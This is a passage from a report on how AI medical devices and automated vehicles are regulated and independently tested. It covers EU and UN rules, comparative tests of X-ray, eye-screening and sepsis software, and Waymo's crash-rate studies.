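Device makers got a smaller concession. Arnold & Porter's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's note from the day of the deal, described it as a limited mechanism whose details were still unknown. The regulation that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit for which products. The Commission may limit a duty only where the product's own law gives equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The duplicate rules on risk management look like good candidates for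 removal under that test, but the rules on training data don't. Makers won't know for certain until the Commission acts, which could be just a year before the duties start.

The same argument now concerns a different bill, the reform of the MDR and IVDR that the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. The reform would relax the classification rules for some devices and abolish the fixed five-year cycle of recertification, according to Trevino in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. It would also make device law the primary framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The industry had sought roughly the same thing in the spring without success.

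Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and kept most of the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The German association of testing companies, TÜV-Verband, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but moving software down to class I would indeed remove the outside reviewer. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, so a company designing an AI device now can't be sure which version of either law will apply when the device is finished.

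### Where makers can get test data

A small company without a hospital partner can turn to TEF-Health, the EU-funded test network for healthcare. According to EBRAINS's *TEF-Health*, the network has 51 partners, including the Charité hospital in Berlin, the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, certification authorities and national metrology institutes such as LNE. They test AI software and robots in real or realistic clinical settings.

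The maker of the lung cancer program could have a partner hospital run it on X-rays that its developers have never seen, and include the results in its file. This would address the leakage problem described earlier, and a notified body would have good reason to give the results more weight than the maker's own. But the maker would still be the customer and would choose what to submit. TEF-Health's current funding period ends on 31 December 2027, seven months before the AI Act's requirements for medical devices begin to apply.

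### Language models

These reviews apply only to products classed as medical devices. An X-ray program clearly is one. A language model can draft a letter, summarise a consultation or suggest a diagnosis, and whether it counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker says it is for.

Under American, British and European law, whether a product is a medical device depends first on its intended purpose. A general chatbot whose maker makes no medical claims is therefore not a device, even if many people ask it about chest pain. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of its chatbot that can connect to users' medical records, and stated that the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. If another company puts the same model into an app and claims that the app can diagnose rashes, the app is a device.

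| Product | US | UK | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chatbot, no medical claims | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Scribe that summarises consultations | Usually sold without FDA review | Probably a device, class I | Depends on what doctors use the summary for |
| Tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors | Exempt if doctors can check the basis | A device, often class I | A device, class IIa or higher |
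| Chatbot that diagnoses patients | A device | A device | A device, class IIa or higher |

The American exemption for doctors' tools comes from a 2016 law. Software is exempt if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, works with medical information, gives recommendations to a health professional, and lets that person independently review the basis for each recommendation. The last condition is hard to apply to language models, because a model can list its sources and reasons, but these may not be what produced the answer, and a busy doctor may not check them. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance in the makers' favour, saying it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. It had previously expected exempt software to offer a list of options.

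A patient-facing product can't use this exemption, and a predicate for open-ended conversation is hard to find, so the De Novo route is more likely. An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025. The agency had not authorised any such product by then.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) considers a language model likely to be a medical device once its developer adapts or markets it for a medical purpose. NHS England applied this to AI scribes in April 2025, advising that a tool that uses generative AI to summarise consultations probably counts as a device and needs at least class I status. British rules still derive from the EU's older directives, which put most stand-alone software in class I. For software in this class, the maker registers the product and declares its conformity without outside review. The MHRA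 has long planned to move much of this software into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

The EU has the strictest written rules of the three, because the MDR puts nearly all software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or above. At least one language-model product, Prof. Valmed, has been through the procedure. This German system answers doctors' questions from a collection of vetted medical documents, and it obtained a class IIb certificate in early 2025. Restricting the sources makes the task narrower and easier to test, as a limited operational design domain does for a vehicle. For a model that answers any question from any patient, a notified body would have to decide what counts as a representative sample of questions before it could judge the maker's results.

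## Medicine: independent tests of products already on sale

Hospitals can buy many certified software products that read chest X-rays. The certificates don't help them choose between products, because each maker supplied evidence only about its own, often using its own images. Finding the best one requires running several products on the same patients' X-rays and scoring them against the same ground truth.

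### One set of patients for every product

*Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) describes how to organise such a test. The testers define the use and the setting, then list every approved product whose intended purpose covers them. They assemble images that no vendor has used for development, with enough serious cases to measure how many each product misses. They set the required performance in advance. They invite all the vendors, but admit only those that agree to have their results published under the product's name. They publish the list of invited companies with the results.

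Maiter, Taylor and colleagues (2026), of Sheffield Teaching Hospitals in England, ran the comparison of seven chest X-ray programs mentioned earlier and published it in *Radiology*. They used 5,235 X-rays, one per patient, that family doctors had requested for any reason between July 2020 and February 2021. For ground truth, they used the diagnoses that the hospital's lung cancer specialists had recorded by August 2021. About a dozen of the confirmed cancers were not visible on the X-ray even with hindsight, so the main analysis used the other 72 (1.4% of patients). All seven products had a CE mark, but only qXR, from the Indian company Qure.ai, also had FDA clearance, according to Hall.

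| | Lowest product | Highest product | Radiologists' reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Share of alarms that were true | 1.5% | 28.4% | about 37% |

The lowest and highest figures don't all belong to the same two products. Three products found more of the cancers than the radiologists had reported, and four found fewer. Each product raised between 10 and 2,039 more false alarms than the radiologists.

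A product can usually increase its sensitivity by raising more false alarms, but that trade-off doesn't explain these results. The product with the lowest specificity must have raised about 2,100 false alarms. The lowest overall accuracy in the test was 58.7%, which allows for only about 32 true alarms from that product. It therefore found fewer cancers than the radiologists, who found 43, and raised nearly 30 times as many false alarms, so it would be a poor choice for any use a hospital had in mind.

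The products also disagreed about which patients to flag, with an agreement of only 0.24 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* shows the X-ray of an 86-year-old woman with a textbook sign of lung cancer. Three products found nothing, and another outlined the right area but labelled it as a partly collapsed lung. A radiologist seeing the outline might still have recognised the cancer, but a system that sent patients to CT based on the label alone would not have sent her.

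If a hospital sent every patient with an alarm straight to CT, the false alarms in this group would cost it between £1,200 and £244,000, depending on the product. Maiter and colleagues recommend a product with high specificity for that use, and one with high sensitivity for sorting a reading list or giving radiologists a second opinion.

The radiologists were a demanding benchmark, since seven chest specialists had written 91% of the reports. The products might compare better with general radiologists. The vendors could also object to part of the scoring, because their products use different labels and the researchers had to decide which labels counted as a tumour alarm. All the images came from one hospital and one X-ray system.

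According to RT Medical, a company that reports on imaging software, the published results don't show which product got which score. A hospital manager can therefore see that the choice of product matters a great deal, but can't use the results to decide which one to buy.

### What happens when vendors stay away

A Dutch programme, Project AIR, had already published results by product name. *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2024) used X-rays from seven hospitals to test products for two tasks. Two programs estimated children's bone age from X-rays of the hand. Their typical errors were 0.57 and 0.63 years, compared with 0.68 for human readers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Seven programs looked for lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer, in 386 patients. Human readers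 had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.81. The programs from Lunit (0.93), Annalise (0.90), Oxipit (0.88) and Milvue (0.86) did better. The researchers found no clear difference between the other three and the readers.

Four of the seven companies in Sheffield had also taken part in Project AIR, but the two tests are hard to compare. The Dutch readers had varying experience, and 144 of the 386 patients had a nodule, according to Diagnostic Imaging. That share is far higher than among a family doctor's patients. Radiologists can also outperform commercial systems. In *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*, two radiologists found 90% and 94% of the nodules on CT scans of 102 patients, while two commercial systems found 80% and 89% and raised more false alarms.

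Only nine of the 17 eligible products took part in Project AIR, which limits conclusions about the market but doesn't affect the comparison among the nine. Four of the nine beat the human readers. Had all 17 taken part, the share could have been anywhere from 24% to 71%. It would probably have been nearer the lower end, because a company that knows its product does badly has the most reason to decline. But companies may also decline for innocent reasons, such as a small company having no engineer to spare.

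Participation was even lower in England's test of software for diabetic eye disease. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues report in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* that they invited 25 companies and gave them 15 months to submit their software, and eight did. Google was among those that did not take part, as was Digital Diagnostics, whose product was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised. The researchers named all 25 companies, so a buyer can ask the other 17 why they did not take part.

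The eight vendors sent their software to a secure server, where the researchers ran it on 1.2 million images from a London screening service. The human graders' answers were in a separate place that the vendors could not reach. The software's job was to pick out the patients whose images a person still had to examine. Five of the eight products did as follows:

| Product | Found among patients who needed referral | Flagged among patients who didn't | All screenings left for human graders |
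| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |

Because the products are named, a screening service can use these results to choose between them. Each of the three products missing from the table did worse on both measures than one of the five in it, at least at the threshold tested. Among the five, the choice depends on how many missed referrals the service will accept to save its graders' time. Most of the missed patients had milder disease. All eight products flagged at least 95.8% of patients with the most dangerous form, about the same as the human graders who normally look first. Some products did worse on older patients. MONA found 90% of the patients under 30 who needed referral, but only 76% of those aged 75 or over.

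Testers can attract more vendors by promising anonymity, but then buyers can't use the results to choose a product. Cleland and colleagues describe a 2021 American test of seven eye-screening programs whose vendors insisted on anonymity. Sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%, and the products did worse than in their makers' own tests. Doctors still don't know which product missed nearly half the patients who had disease. Cleland and colleagues would prefer buyers to require vendors to take part. A national screening contract is valuable enough to make vendors agree, though a single hospital has much less leverage.

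Test results also go out of date as vendors release new versions. In *Lung nodule detection on X-ray*, Besouw (2024) invited the Project AIR vendors to submit updated products and invited companies that had missed the first round to join. Repeating the test on the same confidential images makes the versions comparable, but each round of scores gives vendors some information about what scores well.

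### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known independent test in this field examined a sepsis model that had not needed a regulator's approval. Epic, which makes the patient-record software in many American hospitals, supplied the model. It calculated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Hospitals began using it largely on the basis of Epic's own figures, which gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83.

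Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The hospital was an Epic customer, so this was a second-party assessment. Across 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis, they measured an area under the curve of 0.63. At the hospital's alarm threshold, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of its alarms were correct, so doctors would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had also already noticed many of the patients the model found, which further reduced its benefit. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, only 183 were both flagged by the model and given antibiotics late.

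Part of the problem was that the model's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, measured this effect. When they counted only the scores calculated before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the area was 0.62. When they also excluded scores calculated after doctors had begun to act, it fell to around 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

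Epic objected in 2021 that Wong and colleagues had not tuned the model to their hospital first. In 2022 it released a revised version, which relies less on antibiotic orders and uses a more common definition of when sepsis begins. It also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. That should improve accuracy, but two hospitals with the same product no longer have the same model. A good result in Michigan would be weak evidence of how well the model works at a hospital in Texas, which has to run its own test.

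### Testing at the hospital

Klontzas and colleagues recommend that every hospital test imaging software itself, whatever certificates the product has. The hospital collects recent images that reflect its own scanners and patients, adds the later diagnoses, runs the software and chooses a threshold. It can then run the software on incoming images for a few weeks, recording its answers without showing them to doctors. This reveals practical faults that a test on selected images would miss, such as the software failing on a certain type of file.

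These tests mainly take people's time. A hospital that takes 20 chest X-rays a day for family doctors would need about 262 working days to collect 72 cancer cases at Sheffield's cancer rate, plus several months for the last diagnoses to arrive. Experts also have to settle the disputed cases. In the British trial described below, they reviewed 26,505 disagreements between the software and the radiologists. At two minutes each, that would take almost 900 hours.

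University hospitals can run independent tests. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial tools at one such hospital on 1,707 X-rays, each paired with a CT scan. Vendor A's tool found more fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, while vendor B's raised fewer false alarms for these findings. The published version identifies the vendors only as A and B, so the next hospital has to repeat the work. Smaller hospitals often do no testing. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals, in which 65% used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked it for bias.

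American hospitals, universities and technology companies therefore proposed to share the work. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed a group of laboratories that would test products on data from many hospitals and publish the results. Its co-authors included officials from the FDA and the government's health IT office. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include large hospital groups, Microsoft and Google, planned to certify the laboratories.

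Republican members of Congress objected that big companies would be setting the tests for their smaller competitors. The Biden administration left office without adopting the plan, and in 2025 the health department under President Trump publicly opposed the coalition. The coalition turned to less ambitious projects. One is a standard "model card", on which makers describe their own products. Another is guidance on using AI responsibly, published in September 2025 with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. The guidance advises hospitals to test and monitor AI locally, although they had hoped to share that work.

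### Whether patients benefit

All the tests so far measure software on its own. A doctor using it reads the output, may ignore it, and then has to find the patient an appointment. Few researchers follow the effects that far. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) examined 275 publications, of which 13 measured workflow and four included formal economic evaluations. *Eleven Takeaways from New Analysis of CT-Based AI for Lung Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2026) reports that none of the studies supporting 16 certified products that look for lung cancer on CT scans measured what happened to patients.

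The randomised trial in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* is an exception. It tested qXR, one of the seven Sheffield products, in five English hospital groups between July 2023 and December 2024. Radiologists could see the software's markings on every X-ray. On randomly chosen days, the software also moved suspicious images to the front of the queue. The researchers randomised days instead of patients so that staffing levels would be similar in both groups.

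| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist's report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

When AI prioritised abnormal chest X-rays, radiologists wrote their reports 13 hours sooner, but almost nothing else changed. Patients still had to wait for a scanner, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," said Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays does not speed up lung cancer*. The national target is a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 of the trial's 13,347 CT scans took place that soon after the X-ray.

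The evidence is very strong for CT scans but weaker for diagnosis, since only 558 patients had lung cancer. The results don't rule out a diagnosis time up to 17% (about eight days) shorter. An earlier and much smaller British study cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32 without AI, by having radiographers read each X-ray immediately and send suspicious cases for a CT scan the same day. So faster reading can help, but only if the hospital reorganises the steps that follow.

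The trial could not show whether the software helps radiologists find more cancers, because they had its markings in both groups. One group of patients suggests that it could. In 53 people who turned out to have lung cancer, the software had flagged something and the radiologist had reported a normal X-ray. These patients waited a median of 106 days for their diagnosis, compared with 38 when both had seen an abnormality. But the radiologists had seen the markings and dismissed them, perhaps because so many were wrong. When experts reviewed the disagreements, they found something that needed action in 4,994 of 26,505, or 19%. (The trial's summary gives 6,750, a figure that seems to include 1,756 disagreements nobody reviewed.)

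Software can have a larger effect when the hospital changes who does the work. In a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 105,000 women, the software's score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software also marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Nobody could have predicted either result from the software's accuracy alone.

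### Language models

Independent tests of language models in medicine also date quickly, because the models change faster than researchers can publish. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* describes a test of six models that accept both images and text. The best found 27% of the nodules and the worst fewer than 1%. These were small or older models without special preparation for the task, so the result is a reason not to use those six but is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

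Findings about how models affect users may go out of date more slowly. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details and didn't always pick the right one of the model's suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Testers can find out only by having people use them, because an examination with complete case descriptions would have rated even the 2024 models as excellent.

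AI scribes are easier to test because the hospital can measure the time saved. Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX or no scribe. Doctors with Nabla spent roughly 10% less time on their notes than those without a scribe, but the study found no clear saving with DAX. Doctors using either product reported occasional errors in the notes, which they had to find and correct themselves.

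## Autonomous vehicles: safety cases, audits and approval

An authority that has to approve a self-driving car can't test it on last year's traffic, as a hospital can test an X-ray program on last year's patients, because the other road users would have reacted to the car. It also can't wait for the hundreds of millions of miles of driving needed to test the death rate. The first worldwide rules on automated driving, adopted by a United Nations forum on 24 June 2026, therefore rely mostly on the maker's own argument that its vehicle is safe, and on outsiders who check that argument. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules depend less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the maker's management system, safety case and reports from the road, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

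### Two regulations with nearly the same content

The forum adopted the requirements in two legal forms because its members belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement for places such as the EU, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. Countries that apply the Regulation recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, Canada and China. It also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as in the US and Canada.

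A GTR takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law. A country that finds it can't do so tells the UN why, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin says the US will almost certainly not copy the GTR into federal rules.

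In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object to the Regulation. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules would take effect "roughly one month" after the vote, which may be about right for the GTR but is wrong for the Regulation. The notice puts the Regulation's number, 185, in square brackets, but the UN's working papers of October 2026 omit the brackets.

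Both texts cover vehicles that do all the driving within their operational design domain, whether or not a person has to be ready to take over. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), both texts assume that the software doesn't keep learning in the car and changing how it drives.

### What the maker must show

The maker must run a safety management system from the vehicle's design to the end of its life, with regular internal and external audits. An auditor might pick one hazard, such as low sun blinding a camera, and ask who reported it, who decided how to fix it and whether the camera's supplier was told. The duties extend to suppliers, so the maker's records must also cover software written by contractors.

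The safety case sets out claims, arguments and evidence that a particular driving system poses no "unreasonable risk" in its operational design domain. The rules don't quantify unreasonable risk. Sidley quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS means automated driving system), but what counts as causing a collision is open to dispute.

The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the assessor has to judge whether each method is credible. Late changes to the GTR, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), require the manufacturer to document each simulation tool's scope and limits. Under draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the people who test a car's controls should resemble its future users, so the manufacturer should not use only its own engineers. The guidance doesn't require test laboratories to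 be accredited, but an authority that receives results from an unaccredited laboratory has to check the laboratory's competence itself.

The authority can also run its own tests to confirm the maker's claims, and the draft guidance lets it derive the test scenarios from those claims. The engineering association SAE proposed that the maker should find the root cause of any collision the vehicle has during testing. If the vehicle contributed to the collision, the maker would have to show before approval what it had changed.

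After approval, the maker must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the operational design domain, cybersecurity incidents and emergency manoeuvres among the reportable events. The late changes to the GTR require the vehicle's data recorder to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after.

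Officials are still working out how to apply all this. In September 2026, British officials compared the Regulation's requirements with its provisions for assessing them and found that some of each had no counterpart, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. In an older design, an assessor can check separately whether the car detected a pedestrian, predicted the pedestrian's path and decided to brake. An end-to-end model may have no such steps to inspect, so it is harder to find out why the car hit someone or to reproduce the failure.

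### A safety case for one pedestrian

The maker of an invented robotaxi claims that, on lit city streets in dry weather and at up to 40 km/h, the car stops at night for any adult who crosses in front of it. At 40 km/h, the car covers 5.6 metres in the half second it needs to react. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 10.3 metres, which makes about 16 metres in all. The maker divides the claim into parts:

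| Part of the claim | Maker's evidence | Assessor's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The sensors detect the person at 40 metres | 300 night runs on a track without a miss | Every run used the same dummy |
| The software expects the person to cross | 200,000 simulated crossings | All the simulated people used marked crossings |
| The car stops within 16 metres | 50 braking tests | The car was empty and had new tyres |
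| The car ends its trip when it rains | Tests of the rain sensor | The road stays wet after the rain stops |
| The maker will notice failures after release | A review of every hard braking | A car that misses a pedestrian doesn't brake |

Some of these objections only slightly weaken the safety case. On a wet road, braking might fall to 4 m/s² and the stopping distance rise to 21 metres, but the car still has 40 metres in which to stop. The maker can answer that objection with arithmetic and a few more brake tests.

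A bigger problem is that, by the 3/n rule, 300 runs without a miss can't rule out a miss rate as high as 1%. If each of 100 cars meets ten such pedestrians a night, the fleet could miss ten people every night. To show by testing alone that the rate is below one in 10,000, the maker would need about 30,000 runs without a miss. It will probably argue instead that the car has both a camera and a lidar, and that if each misses one pedestrian in 100, both miss the same one only once in 10,000. That assumes the sensors fail independently, but dark clothing is hard for a camera to see at night, and some dark fabrics also reflect little laser light. If the lidar misses a fifth of the people the camera misses, the combined miss rate is one in 500, which is 20 times the rate the maker claimed. The assessor should therefore ask for tests with the people who are hardest for both sensors to detect.

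A car can also detect somebody and still hit them. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, enough time to stop. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Its designers hadn't provided for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crosswalk. The maker of the invented robotaxi could have excellent evidence for the first line of the table and still repeat Uber's accident because of a failure on the second.

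The assessor can then ask about a person who steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead. The car needs 16 metres to stop, so the claim is false as it stands. The maker can exclude hidden pedestrians from the claim, which would make it nearly useless in a city, or program the car to slow down beside parked vans. The car could stop within 10 metres only if it were travelling at about 30 km/h or less. Whether the rules require it to slow down depends on what kind of human driver the authority compares it with.

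### The "competent and careful" driver

Under the UN Regulation, an automated vehicle must be as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". The UN's older rules for automated lane keeping on motorways include a numerical model of such a driver. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g in another 0.6 seconds.

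At 40 km/h, this driver would travel nearly 13 metres before braking and would hit the pedestrian behind the van at full speed. The robotaxi reacts faster but would still hit the pedestrian, at about 30 km/h. Judged by reaction alone, it beats the benchmark. The model covers competence but leaves out most of what people mean by care. A careful driver might have slowed to 20 km/h beside the van, and from that speed even the model driver could stop in time.

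American investigators are considering this question in a real case. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a primary school. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that in its model a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Waymo's comparison, even if it is accurate, can't answer that because it doesn't cover how the car was driving before the child ran out.

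The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, proposes defining the benchmark by behaviour, such as whether a vehicle anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules and adapts to conditions. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch approval authority is considering a stricter benchmark for automated lane keeping, which would compare the system with a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

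An examiner would notice a car that passes parked vans too fast, but a driving test reveals less about a neural network than about a person. Someone who drives well for 40 minutes will almost certainly recognise a person in a wheelchair or a fallen motorcyclist on the next trip, while a neural network that drives equally well may not. The UK government reasons that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers, but that inference needs evidence from far more than a test drive.

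Britain's Law Commissions also considered two other standards, according to the UK government. One was to match a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. The robotaxi could meet that standard even after hitting the pedestrian, if a court decided that the pedestrian was to blame. The other was to be safer overall than the average driver. That can be measured in principle, but a vehicle could be safer on average while putting pedestrians at greater risk. When an earlier government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

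Consumer Reports (2026), an American non-profit that tests products, told NHTSA that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria. A British proposal of May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have the maker explain how it applies the standard and would let it use either a model driver or a list of behaviours. This is workable, but two makers could then claim to meet the same benchmark using quite different tests. An authority would do well to ask for both, since the model driver is used to check the car's reactions and the list of behaviours to check whether the car got into avoidable danger.

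### Who approves the vehicle or the service

The EU has had its own rules on automated driving since 2022. Under Regulation 2022/1426, a national approval authority and the technical services it designates examine the management system, the traffic scenarios and the maker's test results, including simulation results. According to the Regulation's preamble, the maker must then report data from use. At first, the EU limited these approvals to small series of at most 1,500 cars of one type a year. In March 2026, the European Commission (2026) added technical specifications for cars that park themselves. Much of the UN Regulation will therefore be familiar to European authorities.

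France reviews the safety of an automated passenger service as a whole, including the control room and operating procedures as well as the vehicles. Under a 2021 decree, the service runs on a fixed route or in a fixed zone, and outside bodies approved by the state carry out the review. They examine the design of the technical system, then the plan for the particular route, and finally the complete service before it opens. A review of the shuttle alone would miss dangers such as a stop that makes passengers cross behind a parked bus, or a night shift in which one operator has to watch forty vehicles.

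| Place | Before the vehicle carries the public | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | A national authority approves the type of vehicle | The maker reports to the authority |
| France | An approved body also reviews the service on its route | The operator's safety management remains under outside audit |
| Great Britain (not yet in operation) | Type approval, then authorisation by the transport secretary | A regulator monitors safety data, and separate investigators examine incidents |
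| United States | Makers certify their own vehicles; some states issue permits | Federal crash reports, investigations and recalls |

American federal safety standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but not how software drives. States fill part of this gap. In California, one agency permits companies to test and deploy driverless cars, and another permits them to carry paying passengers. According to Sidley, the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would replace the differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027 on topics including safety cases.

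Consumer Reports warns that under self-certification, a safety case can become an unreviewed statement by the maker, and calls for independent evaluation. The concern is reasonable. In the invented robotaxi example, the assessor found most of the problems by asking questions that the maker had no incentive to ask. However, American companies have driven far more miles without a human at the wheel than European ones, so most of the evidence about real crashes comes from the United States, which has the lightest approval requirements.

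### Crash rates on the road

Waymo has published the most detailed comparison with human drivers. In a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles without anyone behind the wheel, up to January 2025, its researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. There were 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. The researchers took the human rates from crash records in the same cities and adjusted them for the streets that Waymo's cars use. For less serious injuries, they also allowed for crashes that people don't report to the police.

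The 85% figure is based on two crashes, compared with about 13 expected at the human rate. The true reduction could plausibly be as low as about 40%, which would still be a large improvement. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the American death rate of 2013, human drivers would have had only 0.6 deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would prove little. Waymo later extended the figures to 127 million miles, through September 2025, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than expected at the human rate. At the same 2013 death rate, human drivers would have had about 1.4 deaths over that distance.

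The reinsurance company Swiss Re and Waymo used insurance claims to compare Waymo's cars, over 25.3 million miles, with human drivers. The cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have led to about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Claims are a useful check because injured people and their lawyers can file them even if the company disagrees about the crash. But they mostly cover accidents for which the insured party may be liable, so they are little help in judging whether a car could have avoided someone else's mistake. The data also came from Waymo, so the analysis is not fully independent.

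Both studies support the claim that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the streets where they operate. The UK government accepts this but points out that the findings cover only one operator. The findings also don't settle whether the cars meet the UN benchmark, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a driver who is always sober and attentive. It reconstructed a small number of fatal crashes and put each of them in the place of the driver who had to respond. The software avoided 75% of the crashes and the model driver avoided 62.5%, but with so few crashes the difference may be due to chance.

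In late 2025, Waymo announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. The announcement shows that an outsider examined the procedures, but like a process certificate from LNE, the French laboratory, it doesn't give a failure rate.

Comparisons for other companies are harder to make. Consumer Reports wants federal crash reports to include the miles driven in automated mode, because ten crashes in a million miles is a much worse record than ten in a hundred million. It also wants reports to state whether the car was outside its operational design domain and whether a remote operator was involved. In 2026, however, NHTSA asked to renew its crash-reporting programme with fewer requirements, to reduce the burden on companies and concentrate on safety-critical information. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep details confidential. Tesla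 did so for the descriptions in its 2025 robotaxi crash reports, so outsiders could count the crashes but couldn't judge what the software had done.

### What stays hidden without a duty to report

Some dangerous behaviour never appears in crash statistics. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, found from its buses' cameras that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses whose lights were flashing. The district counted at least 19 violations, some of them after Waymo had told it about a software fix. The cars hit no children, so there were no crashes to report. NHTSA had opened an investigation after a similar incident in Atlanta, and in December Waymo recalled the software of more than 3,000 vehicles.

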